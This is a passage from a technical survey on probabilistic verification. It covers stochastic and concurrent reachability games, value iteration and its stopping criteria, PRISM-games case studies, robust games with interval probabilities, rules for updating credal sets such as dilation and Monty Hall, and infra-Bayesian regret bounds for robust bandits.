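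A modeller can make simultaneous moves sequential by letting the environment move second. The controller's guarantee is then valid but may be too pessimistic. If the controller moves second instead, the guarantee may be too high.

### Value iteration on the road game

The robot's game has four states: the kerb, the crossing, across and failed. Let k be the value at the kerb, where the robot moves, and d the value at the crossing, where the driver moves. They satisfy

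k = max(0.6, d) and d = min(0.9, 0.3 + 0.6k).

Value iteration starts with both numbers at 0 and applies the right-hand sides repeatedly. After n rounds, it gives the probability of getting across within n moves that the robot can guarantee. Starting both at 1 instead gives upper bounds.

| Round | Kerb, lower | Crossing, lower | Kerb, upper | Crossing, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
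| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.660 | 0.696 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 20 | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.752 | 0.752 |

In the lower bounds, the underpass looks better for the first two rounds because the robot has had too few attempts at the crossing. From the third round on, the crossing is better. Both sequences approach 0.75, the probability that the robot eventually gets across if it always uses the crossing and no driver ever stops. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.1, which gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1).

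Neither player needs memory or randomisation in any turn-based reachability game with finitely many states. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits this result to Anne Condon's 1992 work.

### Wrong answers from stopping too early

Many tools stop value iteration when two successive rounds give nearly the same numbers. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) warns that this rule can produce arbitrarily wrong results.

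Suppose a machine fails dangerously with probability 0.0000001 each second, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. The probability that it eventually fails dangerously is 1/2. Starting from 0, the first round of value iteration gives 0.0000001. If the tool stops when the value changes by less than 0.000001 between rounds, it stops after this round and reports 0.0000001 instead of 1/2.

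Upper bounds reveal the error. After the first round, the upper bound for the machine is still 0.9999999, so a tool that runs until the two bounds meet will continue. It needs about 69 million rounds to bring them within one millionth of each other, but if it stops earlier, the interval between them will be visibly wide.

However, upper bounds can get stuck above the true value. Suppose a robot can walk freely between two spots, A and B, and can leave B through an underpass that works with probability 0.6. If both bounds start at 1, they stay there because the robot can always move to the other spot, whose bound is also 1, even though the true value at both is 0.6. Sets of states in which a run can circulate forever like this are called end components. In an MDP, merging the states of each end component into one fixes the problem.

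Merging a loop's states into one can fail when both players have choices inside the loop. For example, suppose a guard sends a robot to one of two doors, and the robot can try the door or return to the guard. The first door leads to the target with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.7. The guard always chooses the first, so the value is 0.4 at the guard's post and at the first door, but 0.7 at the second. A single merged state cannot have both values. If the doors' probabilities also have to be computed, the algorithm may never determine whether they are equal.

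Kelmendi and colleagues therefore leave the game unchanged. In each round, they use the current lower bounds to find groups of states where Max might cycle without making progress, and reduce the upper bounds there to the upper bound of Max's best exit. The lower and upper bounds then both converge to the value. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) extends two-sided bounds to concurrent games. Of two earlier published attempts, one could return upper bounds below the true value, and the other did not converge in games with end components.

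If reaching the target is harmful, the environment plays Max and the controller plays Min. Correct upper bounds hold at every round, so a verifier can stop as soon as the bound is low enough.

### Hide-or-run

In a concurrent reachability game, Max may have no strategy that attains the value. The standard example is hide-or-run, which *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* attributes to Kumar and Shiau (1981). Max is hiding behind a bush and wants to get home dry, and Min has one snowball. In each round, both players choose their actions at the same time.

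| | Min throws | Min waits |
|---|---|---|
| Max runs | Max gets hit | Max gets home |
| Max hides | Min has no snowball left, so Max gets home | another round |

Suppose Max runs with probability ε in every round, and Min throws with probability x. Max's probability P of getting home satisfies

P = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)P,

and therefore

P = 1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

This is lowest when x = 1, where it equals 1 − ε. Considering a constant x is enough because, once Max's strategy is fixed, Min faces an MDP in which a memoryless strategy is optimal. If Max runs with probability 1% in each round, the guarantee is 99%, but Max takes 100 rounds on average to get home if Min never throws.

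Max can thus guarantee any probability below 1, so the value is 1, but Max cannot guarantee 1 itself. If Max never runs, Min waits forever. If Max runs with positive probability in some round, Min can wait until then and throw. A deterministic Max can guarantee only 0, because Min can predict the round in which Max will run.

A player who chooses by looking only one round ahead will hide in every round and never get home. This is because, if another round is worth 1, hiding guarantees 1 and running does not.

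Grobelna and colleagues add a slippery path. If Max runs while Min waits, Max either gets home, slips and stays put, or falls and gets wet, each with probability 1/3. The value is now 1/2, and Max still cannot attain it.

In games with finitely many states and actions, the player who tries to avoid the target has an optimal strategy. A controller that must avoid harm can therefore achieve its best guarantee exactly, while one that must reach a goal may only come close to it. If an attacker plays Max in hide-or-run, the right upper bound on the probability of harm is 1, even though no attack strategy guarantees success.

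### Complexity

The table compares the problem of deciding whether the value of a reachability game is at least a given number.

| Model | Strategies that suffice | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial time |
| Turn-based game | memoryless, deterministic | in NP and in coNP |
| Concurrent game | memoryless, randomised, though Max may only get arbitrarily close to the value | in PSPACE |

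A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer, and in coNP if it can quickly check a proof of a "no" answer. For a turn-based game, a good strategy for Max is a proof of "yes". Fixing that strategy leaves an MDP for Min, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A good strategy for Min proves "no" in the same way. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding these strategies.

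In a concurrent game, each round of value iteration solves a small simultaneous game at every state, usually by linear programming. Grobelna and colleagues report that the number of rounds can be doubly exponential in the worst case, even in a game where every state has value 1. Their stopping rule can detect when an easier game has converged sooner, but it does not remove this worst case. Value iteration is still the usual choice in practice because exact methods are too slow.

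### PRISM-games

PRISM-games is an extension of PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models. As *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains, the modeller describes a system as modules with finitely many variables and commands that update them at random. The tool builds all the reachable states and checks a property written in a logical language. It can also produce a strategy that the designer can export and simulate. A typical property, slightly simplified, is

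```
<<user>> Pmax=? [ F sent >= 3 ]
```

This denotes the largest probability that the user can guarantee, against all the other players, of eventually sending at least three messages. F means "eventually". Version 3.0, described in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020), added concurrent games and properties for players with different goals. PRISM's list of published applications includes autonomous urban driving, sensor networks and attacks on a system that tracks goods by radio tags.

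A designer may want a controller to have more than one permitted action in a state. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) uses PRISM-games to find "multi-strategies", which allow this. The guarantee holds however the controller later chooses among the permitted actions, just as a bound for an open design holds for all its refinements. The test cases include placing services on cloud servers and controlling an Android app that monitors share prices.

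### A drone operator as the opponent

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a surveillance drone that shares decisions with a human operator. It cites an accident in which an operator told a Global Hawk drone to taxi at 6 knots. The drone's planning software instead accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway.

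Their map has six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each waypoint, and nine points along the roads. At a waypoint the operator examines an image, and if the analysis is bad, the drone has to wait and take another image. The operator becomes less accurate when tired or busy. Feng and colleagues base this on general trends in research on human performance, such as a study in which response rates in monitoring tasks levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value.

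The first version of the model is an MDP in which the operator picks roads at three checkpoints with fixed probabilities. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* page notes that these probabilities may be hard to obtain or enforce. The second version is therefore a turn-based game. At each checkpoint, the operator lets the drone pick the road with some probability, and otherwise may pick any road.

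The properties include the shortest expected time to visit three of the waypoints, and the trade-off between time and flights through restricted zones. One of the three roads from waypoint 6 enters a restricted zone immediately. The operator takes that road with a fixed probability in the MDP, but in the game a worst-case operator takes it whenever the decision is not delegated to the drone. If a worst-case operator delegates 90% of the time, the drone enters the zone on at least 10% of its departures from waypoint 6, whatever strategy it follows.

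The game model printed on that page also appears to contain a typing error. When the operator is tired and has a high workload, both outcomes of the random choice mark the image analysis as good, whereas in the MDP version one of them marks it as bad. The error removes some of the delays caused by fatigue, so it can make the expected mission time too short. PRISM-games would not detect it, because the program is valid.

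### A radio jammer and uncertain probabilities

In a second case study, a radio user tries to send messages while a jammer interferes, and both choose their actions at the same time. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) computes the highest probability the user can guarantee of sending at least half as many messages as there are time slots. It first uses exact transition probabilities, then lets each probability other than 0 and 1 vary by up to 0.01 in either direction.

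| Time slots | States | Guarantee with exact probabilities | Guarantee with uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 531 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1,623 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

An uncertainty of 0.01 at each transition lowers the guarantee by 0.04 in the shorter game and 0.06 in the longer one, because its effects accumulate.

In January 2026, He and Parker published a model called a robust concurrent game, which adds nature as a third player to an ordinary two-player concurrent game. If the original two players have opposite goals, nature and the controller's opponent form one coalition, so the game again has two players.

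Suppose there are two channels, and the user and the jammer each pick one. A message gets through with probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if they pick different channels, and between 0.05 and 0.15 if they pick the same one. Nature works against the user and takes the lower end of both intervals. The user and the jammer each choose either channel with equal probability, so the user's guaranteed probability of getting a message through is (0.8 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425. If nature helped the user by taking the upper ends instead, the probability would be (0.9 + 0.15)/2 = 0.525.

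Whether nature moves before or after the players makes no difference here, because the lower end of each interval is always worst for the user. He and Parker prove that the order does not matter for any game of this type with interval probabilities. Their proof relies on rectangularity, which lets nature choose separately for each state and pair of actions. They also require every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero, a condition that Bahmani and colleagues call stability.

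For each state, the algorithm uses the greedy rule for intervals to find nature's worst choice after every pair of actions. It enters the results in a table like the one for hide-or-run, which it solves by linear programming. In the experiments on games with opposite goals, adding uncertainty at most roughly doubled the running time. The largest models solved within the two-hour limit had more than 2 million states. In some models, uncertainty also reduced the number of rounds, which offset part of the extra work.

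### Opponents with goals of their own

A game is zero-sum when the players have opposite goals. A zero-sum game is a natural model of a jammer, but most drivers do not want the robot to fail. The guarantee of 0.75 in the road example comes from the case where no driver ever stops.

An analysis can use better information by limiting the opponent's choices. If evidence shows that each driver stops with probability at least 0.8, whatever happened before, the guarantee at the crossing satisfies d = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.6d), which gives about 0.89. The drone operator's delegation probability works the same way. The remaining choices are still demonic, so the analysis requires no assumptions about what drivers want.

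Equilibrium-based verification instead gives each player a separate goal. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose a robot and a driver reach a junction at the same time, and each either goes or waits. If both go, they collide with probability 1/2. Each player's payoff is 0 for a collision, 0.6 for waiting, and 1 for getting through first without a collision. The table of expected payoffs lists the robot's first.

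| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.6 |
| Robot waits | 0.6, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Two equilibria involve no randomisation. In each, one goes and the other waits, so there is no risk of a collision. In a third equilibrium, each goes with probability 0.8, and they collide with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. He and Parker, following earlier work on PRISM-games, select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. This rules out the third but leaves the other two tied at 1.6.

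A player's expected payoff in an equilibrium is never below what that player could guarantee alone, because otherwise the player would gain by switching to the guaranteed strategy. Equilibrium analysis can therefore give better numbers than zero-sum analysis, but the equilibrium strategy does not guarantee them. Suppose the designer chooses the equilibrium in which the robot goes, and certifies a collision probability of 0. If the driver is in a hurry and values waiting at only 0.4, the driver will go too, and the collision probability is 1/2. The same happens if the driver has the assumed payoffs but expects the robot to wait.

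A zero-sum analysis bounds the probability of a collision at 1/2 if the robot goes and 0 if it waits, whatever the driver wants. But a robot designed only to minimize this bound may give way to every driver, even when nearly all of them would have let it through.

In He and Parker's stochastic games with uncertain transition probabilities, two players have different goals, and nature opposes both by minimising their total payoff. A robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium for all permitted transition probabilities. Such an equilibrium might not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each set of probabilities separately, because a change in the probabilities can give one player a reason to switch strategies.

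He and Parker test this method on two robots that move around a grid. They add up the robots' probabilities of reaching their goals without a collision under a time limit, so the total is at most 2. With 226 states, allowing the transition probabilities to vary by 0.01 lowers the total from 1.55 to 1.50. With 20,450 states, the total falls from 0.49 to 0.40, and the running time rises from about 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

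If both robots belong to one fleet, the designer can program them to follow the chosen equilibrium. But a verifier can only assume a human driver's goals, so one who uses an equilibrium to bound harm also has to bound the probability that the driver deviates from the equilibrium.

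## Updating a set of distributions on evidence

When a sensor reading or a failed test provides new evidence about a system, Bayes' rule can be used to update a single distribution. There are several competing rules for updating a credal set, and they can lead to different actions.

### The generalised Bayes rule

The standard method is to condition every distribution in the set on the evidence and then take the smallest and largest results. Liell-Cock and Staton illustrate it with a family that has one human child and one child adopted from another planet. The human child is a boy with probability 1/2, and the probability that the alien child is a boy is unknown. The problem is to find the probability that both are boys, given that at least one is.

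Let a be the probability that the alien child is a boy. Both children are boys with probability a/2, and at least one is a boy with probability (1 + a)/2. The probability that both are boys, given that at least one is, is therefore a/(1 + a), which rises from 0 to 1/2 as a goes from 0 to 1. Setting a = 1/2 gives 1/3, the familiar answer for two human children.

The numerator and denominator must use the same value of a. The upper probability of two boys (1/2) and the lower probability of at least one boy (also 1/2) come from opposite assumptions about the alien child, so dividing the first by the second would give 1, which is twice the true maximum.

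For a general payoff f and evidence E, the lower conditional expectation is the number c that solves

L(1_E × (f − c)) = 0,

where 1_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. Walley calls this the generalised Bayes rule. In betting terms, someone buys f at price c, and the deal is off if E does not happen. Under a distribution P, the expected gain from this deal is P(E) × (E_P(f given E) − c). If every P in the set gives E a positive probability, the smallest gain is zero exactly when c is the smallest conditional expectation, so the equation agrees with conditioning every member.

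### Evidence with a lower probability of zero

The equation can have many solutions if some distribution in the set gives the evidence probability zero. Suppose the evidence E is that a warning light comes on, which has a probability between 0 and 0.2, and that there is a fault in one out of ten cases when the light is on. If f is 1 when there is a fault and 0 otherwise, the expected gain is P(E) × (0.1 − c). Its smallest value is 0 for every c up to 0.1, because P(E) may be 0, so all these values of c solve the equation.

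Walley describes two ways to proceed. Natural extension draws only the conclusions that follow from the earlier betting prices. Someone who would pay nothing for a bet that the light comes on has not committed to anything about what happens if it does, so the probability of a fault can be anything from 0 to 1. Regular extension takes the largest solution, which means dropping the distributions that gave the evidence probability zero and conditioning the rest. The probability of a fault is then exactly 0.1.

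*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses regular extension. That seems more sensible here, since a distribution under which the light could not come on is wrong once it has come on. The result of natural extension can also change abruptly with a tiny change in the model. If the light's lower probability were one in a billion instead of zero, natural extension would give exactly 0.1 too. Its bounds are never narrower than those of regular extension, so they are safe for a verifier but often useless. If even the upper probability of the evidence is zero, neither method helps, because every distribution in the set gives probability zero to something that happened.

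### Monty Hall after a door opens

In the Monty Hall problem, the probability that switching wins is exactly 2/3 before any door opens, even if the host's habits are unknown. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host then opens door 3. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1 and he could open either door 2 or door 3.

The probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 is q/3. The probability that the car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is 1/3, because he has no other choice when the car is there. If he opens door 3, switching to door 2 therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + q), which ranges from 1/2 to 1. If he opens door 2 instead, switching wins with probability 1/(2 − q), which has the same range.

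For any host, switching wins with probability 2/3 when averaged over the doors he might open. With q = 1, for example, he opens door 3 two times out of three, and switching then wins half the time. When he opens door 2, switching always wins. Switching does worst after door 3 opens if q = 1 and after door 2 opens if q = 0, so no host can make both cases bad. The interval from 1/2 to 1 does not show this.

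### Dilation

The probability of winning by switching becomes less precise whichever door the host opens. This effect is called dilation, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied it in 1993. Dilation is easiest to see with two coins. X is a fair flip, and Y is an independent flip of a coin with an unknown probability q of heads. Someone who can see both coins announces only whether they match.

They match with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. X is heads with probability q given a match and 1 − q given a mismatch, so either announcement widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. In Ellsberg's urn, only the report "not blue" widens the probability of red, because "blue" would reduce it to exactly 0.

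Dilation is not absurd in itself. A match would be strong evidence of heads if q were known to be 0.9, and strong evidence of tails if q were known to be 0.1. Without knowing q, the listener cannot tell whether a match is evidence of heads or of tails.

It has strange effects on decisions, though. Suppose an agent ranks options by their lower expectation and holds a ticket that pays $100 if X is heads. After the announcement, a dealer will offer $10 for the ticket.

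- Without the announcement, the ticket has an expected value of $50, and the agent keeps it.
- After "match", its lower expectation is $0, so the agent sells it for $10.
- After "mismatch", its lower expectation is also $0, and the agent sells again.

An agent who foresees this would pay up to $40 not to hear the announcement. If the dealer's offer were close to zero, the agent would pay almost $50. An agent with a single distribution would never pay to avoid free evidence, because they can always ignore it, and updating by Bayes' rule never makes a worse choice look better on average.

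### When the best plan does not survive the evidence

The ticket holder's trouble comes from four assumptions, each of which looks reasonable.

1. Before the evidence arrives, the agent ranks plans by their worst-case expected value over the credal set.
2. Afterwards, the agent conditions every distribution and ranks the available actions by their new worst case.
3. A plan that was best beforehand is still best after the evidence.
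4. Any closed convex set of distributions can describe the agent's uncertainty.

Grünwald and Halpern show that these cannot all hold, using an example equivalent to this one. A forecaster knows that it will rain tomorrow with probability 2/3. She will see an old barometer that reads high or low, but has no idea how its readings relate to rain. Her best plan is to predict rain whatever it reads, which is wrong with probability 1/3. Once she sees the reading, the conditional probability of rain can be anything from 0 to 1, and her best choice is to toss a fair coin, which is wrong with probability 1/2. She knows in advance that she will abandon her plan and that doing so will make her forecasts worse.

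Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict with two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. If the bookie chooses a distribution before the evidence appears, the plan the agent made beforehand remains optimal afterwards. If the bookie chooses after seeing the evidence, conditioning is optimal. The inconsistency arises when the agent plans for one game and then acts as if playing the other.

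Anyone verifying a program therefore has to determine whether the unknown is settled before or after the evidence is seen. The barometer's construction and the host's habits are fixed beforehand, so they fit the early bookie. An attacker who chooses an action after seeing the same sensor reading as the controller fits the late bookie.

### Keeping to the plan or enlarging the set

One reply is to reject the second assumption and have the agent keep to its original plan. This is often easy for a controller, because the designer fixes its program before it runs. The program can specify an action for every possible observation, and the designer can choose between programs by comparing their worst cases over the whole run.

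This takes more computation, since the best action after one observation may depend on the plan for all the others. The guarantee also covers only the average over observations. A ticket holder who plans to keep the ticket has an expected $50 beforehand, but after hearing "match", the chance of winning could be zero, so the $50 is not a bound for someone who has already heard the answer. A controller that plans again during the run has to store the original problem, or it will end up with the behaviour that the plan was meant to prevent.

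Another reply is to restrict the fourth assumption to rectangular sets. For a single observation, a set is rectangular if it contains every combination of a permitted distribution over observations and a permitted conditional distribution after each observation. The same condition lets nature choose separately at each state of a robust MDP. With a rectangular set, the worst case before the observation is an average of the worst cases after each possible observation, so choosing the best action after each one also gives a best plan.

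Grünwald and Halpern prove this for finite problems. If every distribution in the set also gives every observation a positive probability, the plans that are best before the observation are exactly those that are best after it. Grünwald and Halpern credit the general condition to Epstein and Schneider (2003), who treated sequences of observations and complete rankings of plans. Epstein and Schneider also proved a converse, that an agent with consistent preferences of this kind can be described by a rectangular set.

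An analyst can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. This makes the agent consistent by making them as uncertain before the evidence as conditioning would make them afterwards, but it can remove the knowledge that made the plan good. For the two coins, the enlarged set includes a distribution under which X is heads after both announcements, so the flip is no longer known to be fair. In the barometer example, the enlarged set contains every joint distribution of readings and rain, so the figure of 2/3 no longer holds. In Monty Hall, it includes a distribution that puts the car behind door 1 half the time, so switching is guaranteed to win only with probability 1/2, even before a door opens.

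### Discarding distributions or evidence

The generalised Bayes rule treats a distribution that gave the evidence a very low probability the same as one that gave it a high probability. Suppose a crate of parts comes from one of two suppliers, and nobody knows which.

| | Share of parts that are blue | Blue parts that work | Red parts that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 90% | 90% | 10% |
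| Supplier B | 10% | 10% | 90% |

A part works with probability 0.82 whichever supplier sent it. If an engineer draws a blue part, conditioning on its colour puts the probability that it works between 0.1 and 0.9. Even 20 blue parts in a row would not remove supplier B from the set, although such a run would have a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ if B had sent the crate.

Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler analysed in 1993, keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions them on that evidence. Here it keeps supplier A and gives 0.9. A simpler rule ignores the colour and gives 0.82. The table compares the three rules on this example and the two earlier ones.

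| Rule | The blue part works | X is heads after "match" | Switching wins after door 3 opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition every member | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Ignore the evidence | 0.82 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Maximum likelihood does not reduce dilation in the two-coin example, because every value of q gives a match the same probability and the rule therefore discards none of them. In Monty Hall the rule is unsafe. If the host opens door 3, the rule keeps only q = 1, the value that makes this most likely, and a contestant who stays with door 1 then loses with probability 1/2. If he opens door 2, the rule keeps only q = 0 and again gives 1/2. A verifier who used this rule to bound harm would report 1/2 after either observation, although a contestant who always stays loses with probability 2/3 overall.

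Ignoring the evidence is sometimes optimal. Grünwald and Halpern show that this holds if, for every permitted distribution of the unknown quantity, the set contains a joint distribution that gives the quantity the same distribution but makes the evidence independent of it. Under that joint distribution, the evidence carries no information about the quantity, so no plan can do better than one that ignores it. Such a plan also performs equally well however the evidence and the quantity are related. The barometer satisfies this condition because it may read at random, and so do the two coins, because q may be 1/2.

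Calibration is another reason to ignore the barometer. A forecaster who conditions says the probability of rain is "between 0 and 1" after either a high or a low reading, yet the probability of rain over all those days is exactly 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern call an update rule calibrated if its bounds match those the original set implies over all the occasions on which the rule would give them. Ignoring the barometer is calibrated in this sense, while conditioning is not, although it is for sets that are convex and rectangular.

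The condition fails in Monty Hall because the host never reveals the car, so the opened door is never independent of where the car is. Grünwald and Halpern add a small extra penalty ε for switching to a wrong door. The best plan beforehand is still to switch every time, which wins with probability 2/3. A contestant who conditions on the opened door switches with probability 1/(2 + ε), just under one half, and wins about half the time. A contestant who ignores the host keeps the original door and wins with probability 1/3. No form of conditioning, whether on the opened door or on nothing, produces the best plan.

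### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

All the update rules so far assume that the credal set contains the truth. A learning system usually starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, and the problem is called realisable if one of them is a complete and correct description. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that realisability is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. An exact description of the world would be far too large for the agent to store or compute with.

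Other learners make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. If Alice uses one that doesn't, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a general and natural class without this defect is known as the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that it is still open.

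The usual response is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. In many settings this is computationally hard or needs too much data, even when the realisable version is easy.

Infra-Bayesianism is a different response. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, for cases where the true distribution may not be among the agent's models. A hypothesis specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest to a credal set. The agent needs only one hypothesis that is correct about the features it specifies. The hypothesis that anything can happen always qualifies but guarantees nothing, so the method's usefulness depends on having a more informative true hypothesis.

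*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets the traffic lights in a small town each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is an unknown constant, but the split between them depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis fixes the expected total and allows any split. The program can learn this total from experience without modelling why people choose the beach or the cinema.

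The lesson series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the same idea to large MDPs by merging detailed states into coarser ones, much as a grid of cells replaces a drone's exact position. The agent then has guarantees for the full model without knowing the model's details.

### An update that keeps track of other branches

Kosoy and Appel's theory also has its own reply to the problem of dynamic consistency. It replaces credal sets with infradistributions, which are more general. Each element of an infradistribution is a pair (m, b). Here m assigns non-negative weights to outcomes, like a distribution, except that the weights need not add up to one, and b is a non-negative number. The value of a payoff f is

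min over all pairs (m, b) of [ m(f) + b ],

where m(f) is the weighted sum of f. The set of pairs is closed and convex, and its scale is fixed so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1. A credal set is the special case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is zero.

Updating on evidence E requires both changes. The new m keeps only the weights of outcomes compatible with E, without rescaling them separately for each distribution, so it still shows how probable each distribution made E. The new b adds the expected payoff the agent's plan would have earned if E had not happened.

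Suppose the ticket holder plans to keep the ticket after "mismatch", and the announcement is "match". If Y's coin has bias q, the mismatch branch contributes $100 × (1 − q)/2 to the plan's expected value. Keeping the ticket now adds $100 × q/2, and selling it adds $10 × 1/2.

| Bias q | From the mismatch branch | Total if the agent keeps the ticket | Total if the agent sells it |
|---|---|---|---|
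| 0 | $50 | $50 | $55 |
| 1/2 | $25 | $50 | $30 |
| 1 | $0 | $50 | $5 |
| Worst case | | $50 | $5 |

The agent keeps the ticket, as planned. Ordinary conditioning uses only the outcomes after "match", where the worst bias is q = 0 and the ticket is worthless. But under that bias, a ticket kept after "mismatch" would have been certain to win, and including this value removes the reason to sell.

In general, write L[f, g] for the lower expectation of a payoff that equals f if E happens and g if it does not. The updated value of f is

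(L[f, g] − L[0, g]) / (L[1, g] − L[0, g]),

provided that the denominator is positive. The subtraction and division put the values back on the standard scale. Since they do not depend on f, they leave the ranking of actions as it was before the evidence, which is why the agent stays consistent without needing a rectangular set.

However, the agent has to know g, so it must remember what it would have done on branches that did not occur. A poor plan for those branches can also lead to a poor choice now. If the agent would have sold the ticket after "mismatch", that branch contributes $5 whatever q is. The worst-case total after "match" is then $5 for keeping the ticket and $10 for selling it, so the agent sells. The update preserves the ranking of actions for a given plan on the other branches, but finding the best plan still requires comparing whole plans.

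*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses related objects to study problems in which the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a small payment. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a large prize, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that considers only the tails branch refuses to pay, so it never receives the prize.

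### Learning a credal set by trial and error

The learning results concern a repeated decision that Kosoy calls an imprecise bandit and later papers call a robust bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and each available action is called an arm. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each arm. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner does not know which. In each round:

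1. The learner picks an arm.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that h* assigns to that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that a learner who knew h* could guarantee with a single arm. The regret after T rounds is

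R = T × V* − the expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round eventually reaches V* or comes arbitrarily close to it. The average may exceed V*, because the adversary may not choose the worst outcomes. If several hypotheses are true, this bound holds for the one with the highest V*.

Adversarial learning usually compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight instead of with V*. Appel and Kosoy avoid this stricter standard because, in some robust MDPs, regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

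The learner forecasts with an algorithm that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts contradict it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The bettor for a true hypothesis therefore cannot profit for long, so the forecasts must soon become consistent with that hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, the forecasts' total squared error, measured by a standard distance between distributions, stays below about 12.2 with 99% confidence, however many rounds there are.

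Forecasts that respect a true hypothesis can still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, and the arm's actual average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecast reward exceeds what the learner receives.

The learner then chooses arms to limit its regret under all hypotheses that its next observation could not easily distinguish from the current forecast. Appel and Kosoy define a number that measures how large this regret can be. If that number falls at least as fast as some power of the permitted forecasting error, and the total errors grow slowly enough, regret is at most of order T^p for some p below 1. If the number falls more slowly than every power, no learner can achieve such a bound.

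The table lists the main bounds. It omits logarithmic factors and, in the bandit rows, quantities that depend on the geometry of the constraints.

| Setting | Source | Regret | Polynomial-time learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear robust bandits | Kosoy | Z² √(WT) | not shown |
| Linear robust bandits | Appel and Kosoy | Z √(WT) | not shown |
| Robust MDPs in T episodes | Appel and Kosoy | H √(S³AT) | not shown |
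| Linear robust bandits with ball-shaped sets | Kosoy and Pathak | √T times a polynomial in the dimensions | yes |

Z is the dimension of the hypothesis class and W is the number of constraints that a hypothesis places on the outcomes. For the MDPs, H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. "Linear" means that each hypothesis consists of linear equations for the outcome probabilities or average outcomes, such as one that fixes the expected total for trips to the beach and the cinema. The bound for MDPs also assumes that, under at least one permitted behaviour of nature, the expected total reward from any point in an episode onwards is at most 1.

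These bounds limit total regret, not the harm in any one round. A learner may cause many accidents early on and still have low regret after a million rounds. Every setting in the table also starts afresh with each round or episode, so none covers an accident that permanently damages the system. A verifier could use such a learner to improve performance among actions already shown to be safe by a separate argument.

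### A fast learner and the limits on faster ones

Kosoy and Pathak give the polynomial-time learner in the table. Their result assumes that the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in a multidimensional space, that the reward is linear, and that the equations are not nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. Near tangency, a tiny error in the learned equations can cause a large error in the set of outcomes the adversary can produce.

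The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it currently considers possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner at first assumes the adversary can do very little.

1. For each arm, compute the worst reward over all outcomes, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. Pick the arm with the highest result.
2. Play this arm repeatedly and keep track of the average outcome.
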